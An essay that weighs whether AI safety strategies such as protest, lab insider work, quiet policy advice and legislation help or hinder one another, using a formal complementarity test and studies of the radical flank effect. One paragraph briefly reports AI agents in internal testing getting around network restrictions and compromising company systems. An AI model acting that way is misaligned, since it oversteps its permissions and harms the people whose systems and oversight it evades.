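# Whether AI Safety Strategies Strengthen One Another

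## The strategies, the claims that they help one another, and how to test such a claim

AI safety is the effort to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including a loss of human control over AI systems. People working on it agree on little beyond that aim. Some march for a halt to the training of more capable models, while others take jobs at the companies that train them, write private memos for ministers, draft laws, run experiments on existing models, or try to keep their own country ahead of its rivals so that it can bargain from a strong position.

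People often defend this spread by saying that the strategies help one another. They argue, for example, that protest makes it easier for company staff to speak up, and that company staff know how to turn a protester's demand into a working procedure. An equally common complaint, often from people in the same field, is that protesters embarrass quiet advisers, who in turn make the protesters look unreasonable. Both camps argue mostly from anecdote and use "help" so loosely that it is hard to say what would prove them wrong.

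### Six strategies

Public campaigning is the most visible of the strategies. Its clearest demand is a pause in training more capable AI models until agreed safety conditions are met. PauseAI, which began work in 2023, organises volunteers in more than 15 countries around that demand and wants a binding international treaty to enforce it. Da Rui and Fournes report in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the group has done this on about $600,000 in total. They explain the need for a campaign with an imagined member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing, because acting would use up political capital and no voter has asked her to. They met a real MEP in a similar position, Saskia Bricmont, at a conference in Brussels in February 2026. She agreed with them and asked for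 more public support.

The crowds are still small. More than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta that February, and a second London march in late November drew "hundreds", according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covers an October protest in which people in several American cities asked Congress to act.

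Other people try to make AI safer from within a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. The founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took this idea furthest when they left OpenAI and built a competitor, arguing that some of the leading companies should be ones that take the danger seriously. Most people who take this approach are ordinary employees who achieve smaller gains. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits safety researchers at the labs with securing large amounts of computing power for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Critics warn of "safetywashing", in which a company points to its safety staff while it keeps building more powerful systems.

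CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, specialises in quiet policy advice. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, its co-founder Charbel-Raphael (2026) estimates that 70% of its work is never seen by the public and consists of memos and letters to individual policymakers. In France, he would rather talk to the two or three people in the executive branch who decide on AI than try to persuade the whole parliament.

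Legislation needs people to write bills and persuade lawmakers to support them. California state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, the 2025 law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI briefs lawmakers one by one under its Direct Institutional Plan. The plan's originator reports in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* that ControlAI briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 publicly supported its campaign for binding regulation.

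Technical research supplies tests and methods. Apollo Research, for instance, runs experiments that look for deceptive behaviour in AI models. A sceptical reader of the ControlAI essay looked up what five of the MPs on its list of supporters had said about AI, and found one speech on superintelligence (AI that far outstrips human ability). Ben Lake, who gave the speech, spent much of it on Apollo's experiments.

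Keeping a national lead is a strategy for governments more than for campaigners. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. The administration restricted sales of such chips to China the following month, and in May 2024 it met Chinese officials in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI. The safety case for a lead is that the leading country can slow down without falling behind and has something to offer a rival in return for restraint.

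The essay *Plan 1 and Plan 2* offers a rougher division of the strategies, which partly explains who favours which. Plan 1 is to stop the race to superintelligence through international coordination and build it safely later. Plan 2 is to make the transition go well even if the race cannot be stopped. People who expect a catastrophe under race conditions lean towards Plan 1, while those who think a modest safety effort might be enough, or at least easier to get than a worldwide slowdown, lean towards Plan 2. Disagreements about strategy are therefore often about how hard the technical problem is, and evidence about protests or lobbying will not settle that question.

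### Insiders and outsiders

Charbel-Raphael divides the field by where people work and how visible their work is. Outsiders use the press, public statements and popular video channels. They are free to say what they believe, including about extinction, and they bet that their message will reach policymakers through the media those policymakers read. Insiders talk directly to whoever is in charge of AI in a given administration, choose their words with care, and accept gradual improvements. Outsiders measure success by press mentions and people reached, whereas one of his own main measures is how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations.

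His examples come from ministries and international forums. If the distinction is extended to company staff, an insider works for safety from within an AI company, a ministry or an international body, usually out of public view, and an outsider works through press, protest, public statements or open lobbying. Some writers use "insider" only for employees of the labs, which makes a civil servant at a government AI institute an outsider. Charbel-Raphael uses "semi-insiders" for groups that deal only with institutions but don't belong to them, and CeSIA, whose work is mostly private, is close to this category.

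He also warns that his contrast combines several others that usually coincide, such as visible and invisible, or legislative and executive. A ControlAI briefing to an MP is private, but it concerns the legislature and ControlAI publicises the result. Some people also work on both sides. Charbel-Raphael spends much of his time with officials and also started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is as much an insider as anyone, and in January 2026 he published a 20,000-word warning to the general public. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

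In practice, the insider and outsider roles differ most in their relation to the Overton window, the range of positions that people can voice in public without being dismissed as extreme. An insider works within the window, while an outsider tries to move it. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI has used this point to criticize how Charbel-Raphael measures success, which is by counting the phrases that officials copy into their documents. Alfour argues that officials copy only phrases that were already acceptable, so a high count may show only that the adviser has fitted in. Charbel-Raphael takes the objection seriously, and he summarizes the difference by saying that the insider climbs to the local optimum while the outsider aims for the global one.

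### The charge that the strategies get in each other's way

Interference occurs when one strategy lowers another's chance of success. The best-developed case that public campaigning does this is *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), by the AI policy writer Leicht. He describes two ways a mass movement could do damage. The first is by association. Few people outside a small expert circle know the arguments for AI safety, so a visible protest will shape what everyone else thinks "AI safety" is, and opponents will blame researchers and policy experts for its worst moments.

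The other concerns the public support that already exists. Politicians treat spontaneous anger as a sign of a wider mood. Once they learn that a funded organisation has recruited the angry people, they can infer much less from that anger, and they may start to discount the anger that nobody organised. Leicht's example is the proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to strip out of a bill in 2025. He thinks the opposition carried weight because it looked spontaneous, and that a prior campaign to build a movement on the populist right could have weakened its influence. That is plausible, but it is a guess about something that did not happen. Leicht concedes that PauseAI did campaign against the ban, but he thinks the effort escaped notice only because the push led by Steve Bannon was so much larger.

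In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) makes the related complaint that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became prominent, used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thinks a backlash was bound to follow and to leave the issue polarised and stuck.

Outsiders make the same charge in return. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accuses Amodei of narrowing the range of actions people will consider and of attacking anyone who speaks too plainly. The originator of ControlAI's plan has a broader complaint. He says that before the briefings began, many experts told ControlAI that it could not talk to politicians about extinction or binding rules. He thinks the same caution keeps producing respectable alternatives to telling the public and lawmakers the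 truth. A donor can fund Anthropic, an engineer can join a lab's safety team or a testing organisation, and a policy specialist can join a think tank that seldom mentions extinction. Each choice is defensible, but he says that together they have drained money and talent from the direct approach for ten years. Unlike Leicht's complaint, this one is about strategies competing for the same people and money, not embarrassing one another.

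*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, where "p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, argues that technical research may also do harm. The argument rests on four claims. First, labs with more capable AI improve it faster than labs with less capable AI. Second, cautious labs, which hold to higher safety standards, develop more slowly than reckless ones. Third, reckless labs are more dangerous. Fourth, without a strong advocacy and policy effort, cautious labs adopt new safety methods and reckless labs do not. The paper concludes that good research under weak governance slows the careful companies and leaves a careless one in front. This conclusion depends most on the second claim. If a safety method also makes a model more reliable, and so easier to sell, a cautious lab may lose no time by adopting it. The harm also disappears if advocacy is strong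 enough to make every lab adopt the method, so the argument implies that technical research needs advocacy.

### Four claims of mutual help

The replies to these charges come down to four claims:

- Pressure from outside widens the range of things that people inside AI companies can say.
- Insiders turn the demands of outsiders into working practice.
- Safety methods that companies develop for themselves become legal requirements for everyone.
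- A country that leads in AI can obtain a treaty that a weaker one could not.

Some defenders make this claim about the field as a whole. Da Rui and Fournes write that the various organisations do jobs that "reinforce one another rather than compete", and cite the movement strategist Bill Moyer, who held that a lasting movement needs four roles filled at the same time. A claim this general is hard to dispute or test.

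### A test for complements

Let V be the chance of a good outcome. V(A) is that chance if people pursue only strategy A, V(B) if they pursue only B, V(A and B) if they pursue both, and V(neither) if they pursue neither. The two strategies are complements if

V(A and B) − V(A) − V(B) + V(neither) > 0.

Rearranged, the condition compares what A adds when B is already under way, V(A and B) − V(B), with what A adds by itself, V(A) − V(neither). Two strategies are complements if each adds more alongside the other than alone. Swapping A and B leaves the condition unchanged, so two strategies can be complements even when only one helps the other. For example, campaigners might help company insiders a great deal and get no help in return.

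An example with invented numbers shows how demanding the condition is. Suppose outside campaigning alone succeeds with chance 0.2, inside work alone succeeds with chance 0.3, either success is enough, and nothing good happens if nobody tries. If neither strategy affects the other, both fail with chance 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the pair succeeds with chance 0.44. That is better than either alone, but less than 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The missing 0.06 is the chance that both succeed, when the second success adds nothing. Strategies like these are backups, each useful because the other may fail.

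If campaigning raises the inside route's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.45, the pair fails with probability 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 and succeeds with probability 0.56. This is more than 0.5, so the two are complements. The break-even point is an inside-route chance of x = 0.375, where 0.2 + 0.8x = 0.5. The table gives the results for other values.

| Inside route's chance while the campaign runs | Chance for the pair | Result of the test | Reading |
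|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.28 | −0.22 | Campaigning does net harm |
| 0.125 | 0.30 | −0.20 | No better than inside work alone |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | −0.14 | Interference, but still a net gain |
| 0.30 | 0.44 | −0.06 | No influence: pure backups |
| 0.35 | 0.48 | −0.02 | Campaigning helps insiders, but too little |
| 0.375 | 0.50 | 0 | Break-even |
| 0.45 | 0.56 | +0.06 | Complements |

Two rows matter most for the dispute between insiders and outsiders. In the 0.35 row, the campaign helps the insiders, but the chance of success with both is still less than the sum of their separate chances. Evidence that outside pressure helped insiders therefore does not by itself prove complementarity. In the 0.20 row, the campaign cuts the insiders' chance by a third, but the total chance of success is still higher with both. Campaigning lowers the total only if it pushes the insiders' chance below 0.125,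 a cut of more than half.

That last figure favours campaigners more than it may appear to, because it assumes that the campaign has a real chance of succeeding on its own. If a pause is instead a long shot and campaigning alone succeeds with chance 0.02, the total falls once the inside route's chance drops below about 0.286, so a loss of less than 0.02 in the insiders' chances is enough to make the campaign a mistake. Equally, a rise to about 0.306 would make the two strategies complements. The value of a long-shot campaign therefore depends almost entirely on its effect on the other strategies. Leicht and PauseAI could agree about how much embarrassment a march causes and still disagree about whether to hold it, because they disagree about whether a pause is achievable.

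"Both are useful", "both are needed" and "one strengthens the other" are three different claims, though people move from one to the next within a single paragraph. The example covers the first and third. The second applies if success requires both the campaign and the inside work to succeed. Each alone then gives a 0 chance of success, and the pair gives 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The two are complements because their combined chance exceeds the sum of their separate chances by 0.06, the same amount by which independent backups fall short of their sum. But the total chance of success is still only 0.06.

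PauseAI's theory of how a pause comes about has this form. Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions: a visible public mandate, agreement among elites that a pause is the responsible position, political will in several major powers, a technical and legal framework ready for use, and the ability to turn a sudden event into political action. They think their movement can supply the mandate, the political will and the ability to act on sudden events, and they leave the rest to policy organisations and credible experts. If all five really are necessary, each group's work is worth nothing without the others'. That gives the groups a strong reason to cooperate, and also a reason to worry about the condition least likely to be met.

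Whether two strategies help each other therefore depends heavily on what counts as success. CeSIA's quiet work aims at additional layers of protection, such as whistleblower rules and incident reporting. Some of these can come about without a movement behind them, but a treaty that halts the training of the most capable systems probably needs one. Two people can apply the same formula to the same pair of strategies and get opposite signs if one counts the treaty as success and the other counts incident reporting.

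The assumption of independence may not hold either. Transformer lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and safety provisions in the EU's AI Act among the inside approach's achievements in government, but reports that the Trump administration rescinded the order and that the EU was about to weaken and delay the Act. Charbel-Raphael admits that access to the executive probably disappears on election day and that public pressure lasts longer. If a hostile government defeats the insiders and also ignores the protesters, the two routes fail together and the pair is worth less than 0.44. In the extreme case, where campaigning succeeds only where the insiders would have succeeded anyway, the pair is worth 0.3 and the campaign adds nothing.

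The test needs one more adjustment to assess the complaint about drained money and talent, because it treats each strategy as either present or absent. With a fixed budget, the choice is between funding one strategy fully and funding each by half. Suppose each strategy's chance of success is proportional to its funding. A half-funded campaign then has a 0.1 chance of success and a half-funded inside effort has 0.15. Together they have a 0.235 chance, which is lower than the 0.3 from putting all the money into inside work. Splitting the money is better only if each strategy has diminishing returns, or if the strategies strengthen each other enough to make up the difference. PauseAI's $600,000 over three years takes little from anyone, so the complaint barely applies to it. It applies more strongly to the well-funded strategies, which are the ones ControlAI criticizes.

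Published estimates rarely include all four numbers. The best-known attempt is by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. In one of his scenarios, Plan D, a lab is careless and at most a few dozen staff do what they can. In another, Plan A, a strong international agreement mostly ends the race and funds a large safety effort. Charbel-Raphael's companion essay, *The current bottleneck is political will*, reports that Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, though he has since estimated a smaller reduction. Charbel-Raphael attributes most of the difference to political will, which partly reduces risk directly and partly buys time to apply technical safety work. Only the part that works by buying time is a complement effect, and the two figures are not enough to separate it from the rest. That would also require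 estimates of the risk with political will but no research, and with research but no political will.

The argument against technical research shows why the V(neither) term belongs in the formula. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 0.10 with neither strategy, 0.08 with research alone (because it slows the careful labs), 0.20 with advocacy alone and 0.30 with both. The test gives 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.08 + 0.10 = +0.12. Research and advocacy are then strong complements, but funding research alone makes a good outcome less likely.

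### What evidence would show an effect

History happens only once, so we can observe at most one of the four values of V. Three kinds of evidence can substitute for the unobserved values, but there is little of any of them for the claims about AI strategy.

The most useful test is a comparison with a similar situation in which one of the strategies was missing. ControlAI's 112 supporters are hard to interpret without knowing how many signatures a less ambitious text would collect. The sceptical reader who looked up the five MPs found that 35 of the 112 were members of the House of Commons, which has 650. He or she compared that with the 33 signatures on an early day motion, a kind of petition among MPs, of 3 February 2026. ControlAI replied that its critic had missed the point, because experts had said politicians would not touch the subject, and they did. It also pointed to two debates in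 the House of Lords that January. ControlAI is right on the narrow point, since even 35 signatures refute the claim that "politicians cannot hear this", but they are weak evidence that the campaign changed what Parliament will do.

Neither figure is evidence about whether briefings and public pressure strengthen each other. Da Rui and Fournes imagine an MEP receiving the same briefing in two situations, one after silence from voters and the other after six months of letters. A campaign could test this by randomly assigning legislators to four groups that receive briefings, letters, both or neither, and then comparing what they do. The four groups would give the four terms of the formula. This would measure votes or signatures, which are a long way short of a good future.

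It is easier to check whether the supposed cause came before the effect, but this proves less. Amodei's account of the backlash passes that check, because the alarming voices came first and by 2025 enthusiasm for AI's opportunities was driving many political decisions. But in between, the United States changed presidents, and in August 2025 a network of political funds called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to back candidates friendly to the industry, as Transformer reported. Either could have changed the politics even without the alarming voices.

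Sometimes the order of events shows influence running opposite to the usual story. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026), from late November, a congresswoman asks how many more engineers and scientists at the leading AI companies need to warn the public before Congress regulates the industry. The insiders had spoken first, and her demand from outside the companies drew on their warnings.

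The hardest step is to rule out a common cause. In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yeni Şafak reported that the November march followed a series of such incidents, which had also prompted warnings from people in the industry. Protests and insider warnings would have risen together after July even if no insider had noticed a protest. Charbel-Raphael thinks such events have more effect than anything campaigners do. He believes that Anthropic's Mythos model, which made officials take AI-driven cyberattacks seriously, and the company's clash with the US Department of War did more to wake people up than any open letter. To separate the influence of campaigners from that of events, one would compare companies or countries that went through the same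 incident under different amounts of public pressure, and check whether their insiders behaved differently afterwards.

Testimony from the people involved is a poor substitute for a test. Charbel-Raphael opens his essay with a list of achievements that he credits to invisible work, including the commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks. A colleague objected that outside pressure may have created the conditions that let insiders push. Charbel-Raphael partly agrees, since English-language press coverage had made many of the doors easier to open, but "someone still had to walk through them". That may well be true of every item on the list, but it could be true whether the two kinds of work were backups or complements, or even if the same results were about to happen anyway. Because most of the work happened in private, few outsiders can check.

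## How radical groups change public support for moderate ones

Leicht and PauseAI disagree about whether a group that goes further than the rest of its movement makes the public think better or worse of the others. Researchers have studied this question for decades in other movements. The sociologist Herbert Haines named this the radical flank effect while writing about the American civil rights movement, and most of the newer evidence concerns climate and animal rights campaigns. None of the studies of the effect below measured opinions of an AI group.

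### Contrast and association

Suppose someone reads about climate activists who throw stones at cars, and then about another climate group that collects petition signatures. The petitioners may seem sensible by comparison, and the reader may like them more, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Or the reader may decide that climate activists are dangerous and think less of the petitioners too, which is called assimilation, or guilt by association. Both effects can occur in the same person at once, and a survey measures only the net effect.

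Moderates and the movement's opponents can both influence whether the public sees moderates and radicals as distinct. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) point out in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* that moderates sometimes publicly disown the radicals, which should strengthen the contrast. But opponents have an incentive to tell the public that the two groups are really one.

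A group can be radical in its tactics or in its demands. Campaigners who talk about shifting the Overton window usually mean that a large demand makes a smaller one seem reasonable. But a radical tactic such as a blockade might make people gathering petitions seem more reasonable without doing the same for any policy. Researchers need to vary tactics and demands separately to tell which is responsible for a change in public support.

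### Studies in which the moderates gained

Haines followed donations to seven major civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970 (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). According to Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, he concluded that the more radical Black organisations brought donations from white people to moderate ones such as the NAACP, and that the "white backlash" did not show up in the donations. Social Change Lab's example of a radical organisation is the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which Martin Luther King led. Few people would call it radical now, because the label depends a good deal on which other groups an organisation is compared with.

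The donations are weak evidence of causation, because civil rights dominated the news when the money came in and donors might have given to the NAACP anyway. Simpson and co-authors add that the influence can run in the opposite direction, since a group that is losing ground to a popular moderate rival may turn to radical tactics to get noticed.

They got around this with two online experiments involving 2,772 participants in total. In the animal rights experiment, each person read about two organisations. The researchers varied whether the first wanted better conditions on farms or a complete end to the use of animals for food, and whether its members held peaceful marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, doused delivery trucks in blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence. The description of the second, People Against Cruelty to Animals, was always the same: it demonstrated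 peacefully outside factory farms. Participants then rated how radical this second organisation seemed and how much they identified with it and supported it.

The climate experiment had the same design, but this time the researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They varied the description of one group, which wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over fifteen years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The table shows average support for the moderate group, whose description stayed the same. The two experiments used different scales.

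| The other group's tactics and demand | Support for the moderates, animal rights | Support for the moderates, climate |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate demand | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Radical tactics, moderate demand | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Moderate tactics, radical demand | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical tactics, radical demand | 5.17 | 72.80 |

Radical tactics increased support for the moderates in both experiments. Averaged over the two demands, support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.31 to 73.15 in the climate experiment. Each rise is about 0.14 standard deviations, which is small. The typical person who read about radical tactics would rank at roughly the 56th percentile of support among those who read about peaceful ones.

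Radical demands had no detectable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment, although participants did notice them, scoring the one-year fossil fuel ban at 66 for radicalness and the fifteen-year phase-out at 40. Radical demands led participants to identify slightly more with the moderates in the animal rights experiment, but not in the climate one. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public treats a group's actions as better evidence about it than its mission statement, which the group has written to make itself look good.

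In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderate group's gain. A radical demand cut support more, from 4.46 to 2.53. These results therefore justify a radical wing only if support for the moderate group matters at least four times as much as support for the radical group.

Simpson and colleagues looked for the reason behind the gain and found the contrast they expected. Participants who had read about stone-throwers rated the moderate climate group's tactics as less radical (15 versus 19) and identified with the group more. They were also more likely to think that other people supported it. After the researchers controlled for this belief, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the moderates was negative. The moderates may have suffered some guilt by association despite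 the contrast. The negative effect may also be an artefact, because the researchers measured these beliefs rather than varying them, and people tend to assume that others share their opinions.

The best-known evidence from a real campaign comes from Just Stop Oil, which demanded an end to new oil and gas licences in Britain. In November 2022 its activists spent a working week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab knew the dates beforehand and had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the blockade, 1,415 of whom answered again afterwards. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports the results in *Nature Sustainability*.

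The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites a widely repeated pair of figures from this survey, in which support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7% of the British population, an increase of about two million people. According to Social Change Lab, those figures measure support for Friends of the Earth's *goals*. Support for the organisation itself rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, which is 2.6 points rather than 3.3. The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in the larger number.

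Neither rise is strong evidence by itself, because the survey had no comparison group that lived through the same fortnight without a blockade, and COP27, the United Nations climate summit, was on at the same time. Differences between respondents are better evidence. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more between the surveys also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth, and chance alone would seldom produce so strong a link (p = 0.007 for support). But the link is modest, with one extra point of awareness associated with 0.09 points of extra support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so if the coefficient is in raw scale points, growing awareness accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support, and something else accounts for the rest.

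People who heard more about Just Stop Oil that fortnight may also have been following the summit more closely. Social Change Lab replies that if climate news in general were responsible, awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have gone with stronger support for climate policies, but the relationship was slightly negative, though not significantly so. That is a fair reply but not a decisive one, since two weeks of climate news could make people fonder of a familiar charity without changing their views on climate policies. Social Change Lab also acknowledges that the survey may have created some of the contrast by asking about both organisations one after the other. James Ozden, its founder and a co-author of the paper, described the result to Grist as a "good-cop, bad-cop approach".

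In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments, which had different results. They wrote fake newspaper articles about a larger and a smaller protest group and gave each participant one of three versions, in which both groups were peaceful, both were violent, or only the smaller one was violent. The text about the peaceful larger group was the same whether the smaller group was peaceful or violent, so any difference in how people saw the larger group must come from the smaller one.

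In the British experiment (485 people), students protested against a university's cuts to sustainable catering, and the violent group harassed passers-by and injured a security guard. Its presence raised support for the peaceful group, measured as willingness to join a protest, donate or share posts, by 0.50 standard deviations. In the American experiment (455 people), the cause was a local ban on fracking, and the violent group rioted and vandalised the mayor's house. Support for the peaceful group rose by 0.16 standard deviations, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Support for the violent group was 0.54 standard deviations lower when the other group was peaceful than when both groups were violent, though the violent group was described identically in both cases.

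Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, his plan for repeating the American experiment, calculated that an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16 requires 615 people per version. Dasch and colleagues had about 150. Their American estimate is still almost the same size as Simpson's 0.14, so the two results agree, and the large British effect is the one that needs explaining. One likely reason for it is that nearly everyone in the British sample already sympathised with environmentalism. Only 6.8% scored at or below the midpoint of the scale.

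The British results also conflict with the idea that moderates gain support by seeming milder than radicals. British participants rated the peaceful group as slightly more extreme when the other group was violent (2.32 against 2.08), yet supported it more. American participants saw no difference in how extreme it was. The moderates' gain in support was associated with people feeling more similar to them, as in Simpson's experiments, but not with seeing them as milder.

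### What extreme protest costs

*The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, is the standard work on how extreme protest damages support for a movement. It reports six experiments with, by Psyciencia's count, 3,399 participants. The movements ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion, and the actions included blocking highways and vandalising property. In all six experiments, people gave less support to a movement that used more extreme actions, and in five they also gave less support to its central cause. The later experiments found that support fell because observers thought the actions immoral, which made them lose their emotional connection to the movement and stop identifying with it. Observers' earlier politics made little difference. *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements*, by Feinberg, adds that support fell even among natural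 sympathisers.

Two of these three authors, Feinberg and Willer, also ran the radical flank experiments with Simpson. The two sets of findings are compatible, because people can turn against a group that blocks a road and think a little better of a peaceful group in the same movement. The evidence conflicts on whether radical tactics change support for the cause itself. Simpson and colleagues asked participants about eating less meat and about climate policy, and radical tactics made no difference to the answers.

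*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, the largest experiment, was a preregistered study of 8,001 people representative of the French public. It showed participants one of four actions: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport, or damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control condition, the extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More extreme actions caused larger losses. A more moderate climate group gained no support, and the study probably had enough participants to detect a gain. If the control condition and the four actions had equal numbers, each had about 1,600 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations 80% of the time, which is smaller than the effect Simpson found.

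Other recent experiments fall in between. Nylund and colleagues compared a peaceful rally with a protest whose activists blockaded and spray-painted property, using 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. The extreme protest reduced support for the activists but did no detectable harm to the wider climate movement or its cause, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). In an experiment by Clara Vandeweerdt, described by the University of Copenhagen (2025), people read news stories about a motorway blockade in Denmark or an interrupted snooker match in Britain. Their concern about climate change and their willingness to act on it did not change.

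Dasch and colleagues review evidence from votes and news coverage, which is more worrying than the evidence from questionnaires, but mixed. Wasow found that violent protest in the civil rights era shifted public discussion from civil rights to "social control" and moved white voters towards the Republicans. Farrer and Klein found that the Green Party lost votes where environmental sabotage had happened nearby. But Shuman and colleagues estimated that during the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, conservatives living near a mixture of violent and nonviolent protest were more supportive of the protesters' main policy goals. A radical campaign against fossil fuels also seems to have improved how the press framed the climate debate.

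### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Simpson and Dasch always showed participants two groups, and compared the effect of a radical neighbour with that of a peaceful one. Their results show which kind of neighbour would help the moderates more if a movement is going to have another group anyway. The French researchers compared protest with a control condition, which is closer to testing whether the protest should take place at all. It is also closer to the test for complements, which compares having strategy A with not having it. In the M25 survey, about 87% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil before the blockade began, so the survey measured how one more week of disruption affected a group that was already famous.

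People in most of these studies rated the moderates a few minutes after reading about the radicals, which Simpson and colleagues warn favours contrast. In ordinary life, months may pass between a story about a blockade and a leaflet from a moderate group, and by then people may be left with only a vague bad feeling about the whole movement. None of these studies varied the gap.

Experiments with invented groups avoid the influence of people's existing opinions, but this also makes them less realistic. Global Warming Warning, the invented moderate group in Simpson's climate experiment, had not faced years of attacks from opponents or press scrutiny of its finances. Friends of the Earth has real opponents, but half the British public already supported it. A small or new group would not have that reputation to protect it from a radical group's mistakes.

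Prior sympathy explains part of the pattern. The largest gain for moderates came from a sample of sympathisers, while the French study of a whole population found no gain. In the American half of Dasch's work, strong sympathisers supported the peaceful group more when there was also a violent one, and unsympathetic participants did not, though the difference between the two sets of participants was not statistically significant (p = 0.107). In the M25 survey, people who knew more about Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies less if they cared little for Friends of the Earth, and more if they admired it. That pattern was clear for overall awareness but not for the change in awareness over the fortnight. If it is real, an average effect near zero could hide slight polarisation, which would matter a great deal for a bill that needs votes from both parties. Simpson and colleagues, however,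 found no difference between Republicans and Democrats.

On the evidence so far, a radical group probably helps moderate groups slightly or not at all, provided people can tell them apart. None of these experiments found that moderates lost support because of a radical group. The results are worse for the cause itself, since two sets of experiments found that extreme protest harmed it, several found no harm, and none found that it won the average person over to the policy. Any benefit therefore consists of members, donations and goodwill for moderate organisations, which are useful but much less than getting a law passed.

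### Does the effect carry over to AI?

PauseAI is radical mainly in its demand for a pause, since it campaigns by ordinary means such as marches. It therefore belongs in the row of Simpson's table with moderate tactics and a radical demand. The moderates' scores in that row are slightly above the baseline, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

These experiments support neither the popular argument that demanding a pause helps by making transparency rules sound mild nor the popular argument that it discredits everyone else. The demand for a one-year ban on fossil fuels did not change support for a group that ran petitions and lobbied governments. The experiments do give reason to expect that demanding a pause will reduce support for PauseAI itself, since the radical demand reduced support for its own group more than blood-soaked trucks did.

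These findings may apply only loosely to AI policy. The experiments measured what ordinary people thought of a group after reading a paragraph about it, but the Overton window moves over years. The people whose speech matters most in AI policy are officials, journalists and company staff, and surveying an online panel reveals little about them.

If another AI group started blockading offices, PauseAI would become the moderate group by comparison. Simpson's results suggest it would then gain public support, provided people could tell the two groups apart.

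Leicht accepts that vocal activists can help moderates, but only while the public sees the moderates as clearly distinct and cannot link them to the protests. His main argument is that AI safety cannot meet this condition, because the same funders are likely to support both the movement and the policy organisations. He adds that MATS, which trains people for careers in AI safety, has begun steering some of them towards movement-building. He says officials in the Trump administration already watch where AI safety money comes from and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the field's major funders. He cites as a precedent the downfall of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, which hurt AI safety's reputation even though it got little coverage as a story about AI safety.

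Researchers who think radical groups can increase support for moderate ones also think this depends on the public seeing the groups as separate. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink, or in extreme cases reverse, if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are one, whether or not that is true. Social Change Lab, writing for readers who doubted that radical tactics could help, said the effect may work best in large movements such as the climate movement, where people can easily tell factions apart.

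Hardly anyone in the general public knows who funds an AI think tank, but congressional staff, industry lobbyists and a few journalists do, and they are the people insiders need. The association Leicht fears could therefore lead these people to stop returning insiders' calls without affecting any opinion poll. Shared funding would hurt insiders even if the marches never became famous, because the people who track the money would know about it anyway. Funders could reduce the risk by not paying for both, as Leicht recommends when he urges them to avoid movement-building.

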